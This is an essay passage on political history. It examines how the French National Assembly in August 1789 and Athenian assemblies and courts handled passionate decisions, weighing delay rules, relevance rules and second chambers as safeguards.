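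The deputies ignored a safeguard against such a night. A week earlier, on 28 July, they had adopted a rule that any legislative proposal must come up for discussion on three different days. When members later objected, one supporter of the decrees replied that a surge of patriotism "does not need three days". Others claimed that the following days of drafting had met the requirement.

The rule failed partly because of who chaired the session. On 1 August the deputies had elected Jacques Guillaume Thouret, a cautious man, as president by 406 votes to 402. He stepped down. Most accounts say this was because of death threats, but his biographer blames his narrow victory and the support he had received from nobles and senior clergy. His replacement, Isaac Le Chapelier, belonged to the group that had planned the evening's proposals, and he ignored demands to follow the rules. Elster thinks Thouret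 would certainly have tried to slow things down.

### What a week of drafting changed

The assembly spent the next week turning the night's resolutions into a decree, which gave the deputies some of the delay they had refused earlier. The final text, in CHNM's *Decree of the National Assembly Abolishing the Feudal System, 11 August 1789*, opens by abolishing the feudal system completely, but its details are more cautious.

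| Institution | What the decree did | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Dues based on serfdom or personal servitude | Abolished them without compensation | |
| Other feudal dues | Let those who owed them buy them out, on terms to follow | People went on paying |
| Tithes held by the Church | Abolished them, provided that other money could support worship and the poor | People went on paying |
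| Lords' courts | Abolished them without compensation | Their magistrates stayed until a new system existed |
| Sale of judicial offices | Abolished it | Holders kept their posts and pay until the assembly arranged compensation |
| Exclusive hunting rights | Abolished them and let landowners kill game on their own land | |

A peasant who heard only the first sentence of the decrees of 4 August 1789 would have thought he owed nothing. The historian John Markoff, whom Elster quotes, describes this as a noble style of sweeping renunciation followed by qualifications that changed its meaning. The University of Oregon's *The Decrees of 4 August 1789* gives a kinder reading, that the decrees left no doubt about the direction France was taking, despite their many qualifications.

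The delay did not make every provision more moderate. On 4 August, the assembly had agreed only that peasants could end the tithe by paying compensation. By 11 August, it had abolished the Church's tithe without compensation. The clergy still firmly opposed this on 10 August, when a day of tumultuous debate settled nothing, but the next day priests hurried to give the tithe up. The deputy Adrien Duquesnoy wrote in his journal that some of them were afraid of violence in Paris. Another deputy reported overhearing a plan to demand a roll-call, so that people in the room could write down who voted no and denounce them as enemies of the people.

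Roll-calls had this effect more than once that year. Deputies normally voted by standing or staying seated, which made it hard for spectators to identify opponents. When the losing side demanded a second vote by name, the result could change. The assembly first voted to give the king an absolute veto over laws, then reversed itself on a roll-call. Moderates also did much better in the secret elections for president than in open votes on policy. A second vote is therefore a poor safeguard if it exposes voters to more pressure than the first.

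The news also spread too fast to recall, because deputies wrote home about the decrees at once. Elster suggests that some may have done so to stop others, or even themselves, from backing out. In September, a letter to one deputy said that landowners probably regretted their "moment of delirium" but asked how anyone could go back on gains already announced. A second ship could still stop the first decision about Mytilene from taking effect, but the French assembly had no equivalent once the peasants knew what it had promised.

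### Whether passion was necessary

The strongest argument against the three-day rule is that it would have protected an unjust system. With time to calm down, the deputies might only have remembered how much they stood to lose, rather than judging more fairly. Elster describes this as a choice between the calm of reason and the calm of interest. The Baron de Custine, a noble deputy, said openly that he opposed any delay that might lead deputies to regret their unselfishness and reverse it.

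Later events give this argument some support. In March and May 1790, the assembly passed laws to try to undermine its own decrees. The remaining feudal dues lasted until July 1793, when they were abolished without compensation. If the deputies had waited three days in August 1789, they might have promised much less, and the peasants would have had a weaker claim against them.

But a good result for the country doesn't show that each decision was sound. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and leading reformer, argued that abolishing the tithe without compensation would raise the value of land and enrich landowners, including many deputies. People accused him of defending his own income. Both charges may have been true, and in a calmer debate the deputies would have had more time to examine who would gain.

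Supporters of haste also said that the violence left no time. Elster concludes that this urgency was an illusion of the kind the three-day rule was meant to guard against. Markoff's figures show that the disturbances had subsided before news of the decrees could reach the provinces, though the deputies couldn't have known this that night. The news may still have helped prevent further violence, since the troubles did not resume when it arrived. Elster's *The two great fears of 1789*, however, describes that summer as an incipient civil war that the concessions barely averted or postponed.

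### Keeping irrelevant appeals out of court

Another approach is to restrict what speakers may say. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle praises the Areopagus, an Athenian court that tried homicides, for forbidding speakers to discuss anything beyond the essential facts. Such a rule leaves little room for two of the means of persuasion he describes, emotion and the speaker's character.

Athens had five special homicide courts (Adriaan Lanni, *The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria*, 2000). Athenians considered them the city's finest, partly because their rule of relevance seemed to make them less open to emotional appeals and to the social standing of the parties. Most cases went instead to popular courts with large juries. There, the parties observed no such rule (Lanni, *The Homicide Courts*, 2009).

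Other historians see less of a contrast. *The Role of the Complaint (graphe / enklema)* cites an ancient description of the Athenian constitution in which both parties to a case swore to speak to the point. Yet surviving speeches from the popular courts are full of personal attacks. Either the oath had little effect, or Athenians had a broad idea of what "the point" included. Speakers also used the rule against their opponents, accusing them of straying from the subject.

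The Athenians' praise is weak evidence that the rule made verdicts more accurate. Nobody compared verdicts in similar cases with and without it. The homicide courts also differed from the popular courts in who judged and how a trial proceeded, so any advantage might have come from those differences. Still, a rule that keeps emotional appeals out, unlike an instruction to ignore them, doesn't depend on judges' ability to set them aside, and experiments on professional judges suggest that sympathy can sometimes influence a ruling even when the law makes it irrelevant.

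Aristotle's *Rhetoric* holds that assemblies need no rule against irrelevant speech. Unlike jurors, citizens in an assembly decide matters that affect themselves, so they can guard against it on their own. Arginusae is a serious counterexample because the assembly was acting as a court, trying eight men for their lives without the restrictions of a homicide trial. A relevance rule might have kept out the survivor's message from the drowning men, but it could hardly have kept out the mourners, since their presence in the crowd was enough to affect the assembly.

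Mytilene fits his claim slightly better, because the Athenians' own revenue and safety were at stake and Diodotus won by appealing to those interests. But the same interests had been at stake the day before, when the assembly voted for the massacre.

### A second chamber

In the Arginusae and Versailles cases, the assemblies broke their own rules because nobody could enforce them. Étienne Dumont, who edited the work of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, saw a second chamber as a remedy. In a passage that he added to Bentham's *Political Tactics*, and that Elster quotes, Dumont concedes that a single assembly can adopt excellent rules for repeated debate, but says it can drop them whenever the leading party pleads urgency. A second chamber whose agreement is required can reject anything the first has passed improperly. Bentham himself thought a second chamber useless or worse.

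*The Federalist*, a series of essays published in 1787 and 1788 supporting the proposed American constitution, made a similar case. Its essays on the Senate, usually credited to James Madison, argue that a large single assembly is prone to sudden passions and to leaders who exploit them. A smaller chamber with longer terms could delay a measure until the public had reconsidered. Madison believed such a body would have spared Athens much anguish, recalling that the city had condemned citizens to death and later put up statues to them.

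Athens did have a second body, however, and it failed to restrain the assembly in the Arginusae trial. The Council drafted the motion to try the generals together, and the assembly then used its authority against the generals. The Council prepared business for the assembly but could not reject its decisions. Its members were ordinary citizens serving for a year, who had no more reason than the voters to resist public anger. Madison's argument depends on the second chamber having both a veto and a different relation to the public.

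Such a veto can do harm, as events in France show. When the deputies first met in May 1789, the clergy, nobility and commoners sat separately. They spent about six weeks arguing over whether to check their credentials together, because the nobles and senior clergy feared this would lead to voting as one body. Many people in the countryside took the inaction for sabotage by the upper classes, and this belief helped drive the attacks of July. A separate chamber of nobles would probably have prevented the vote of 4 August, but the deadlock had already helped create the fear that influenced that vote.

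Fear was also present when the French assembly later rejected a second chamber. A moderate deputy reported that commoners had told him they did not want their wives' and children's throats cut. Meeting in secret might have protected them. The convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors, and its members swore secrecy. But it had only 55 delegates, while the French assembly had more than a thousand, too many to keep a secret.

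### How far the lesson holds

These cases are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they may make passion look more dangerous than it is. Suppose an assembly makes 100 decisions in anger and regrets 10 of them, and makes 900 calmly and regrets 90. The rate of regret is 10% either way. If historians recorded half of the angry mistakes but only one in thirty of the calm ones, readers would find five angry mistakes and three calm ones, and might conclude that anger causes most mistakes. Nobody has compiled a list of Athenian decisions that would show the real rates.

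Calm deliberation can also end in cruelty. Eleven years after the vote on Mytilene, Athens attacked the island of Melos, killed its men and enslaved its women and children. In Thucydides' account of the talks beforehand, the Athenian envoys show little anger and argue from power and advantage, the same kind of argument Diodotus had used to save Mytilene. A second hearing might not have helped Melos unless someone had also changed the voters' view of what Athens stood to gain.

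Delay is easiest to defend when waiting keeps both choices open. If Athens had waited a week before sending its first ship to Mytilene, it could still have killed the men afterwards, but no later vote could have undone the executions. The same reasoning would have justified another day for the generals of Arginusae, if someone could have protected the hearing from intimidation.

When an injustice is already under way, waiting prolongs it. French peasants had to go on paying most of their dues while the assembly worked out the terms of abolition, and the decree of 11 August did not provide for repaying them. The deputies who asked for more time would not have borne that cost, and some of them were receiving the dues.
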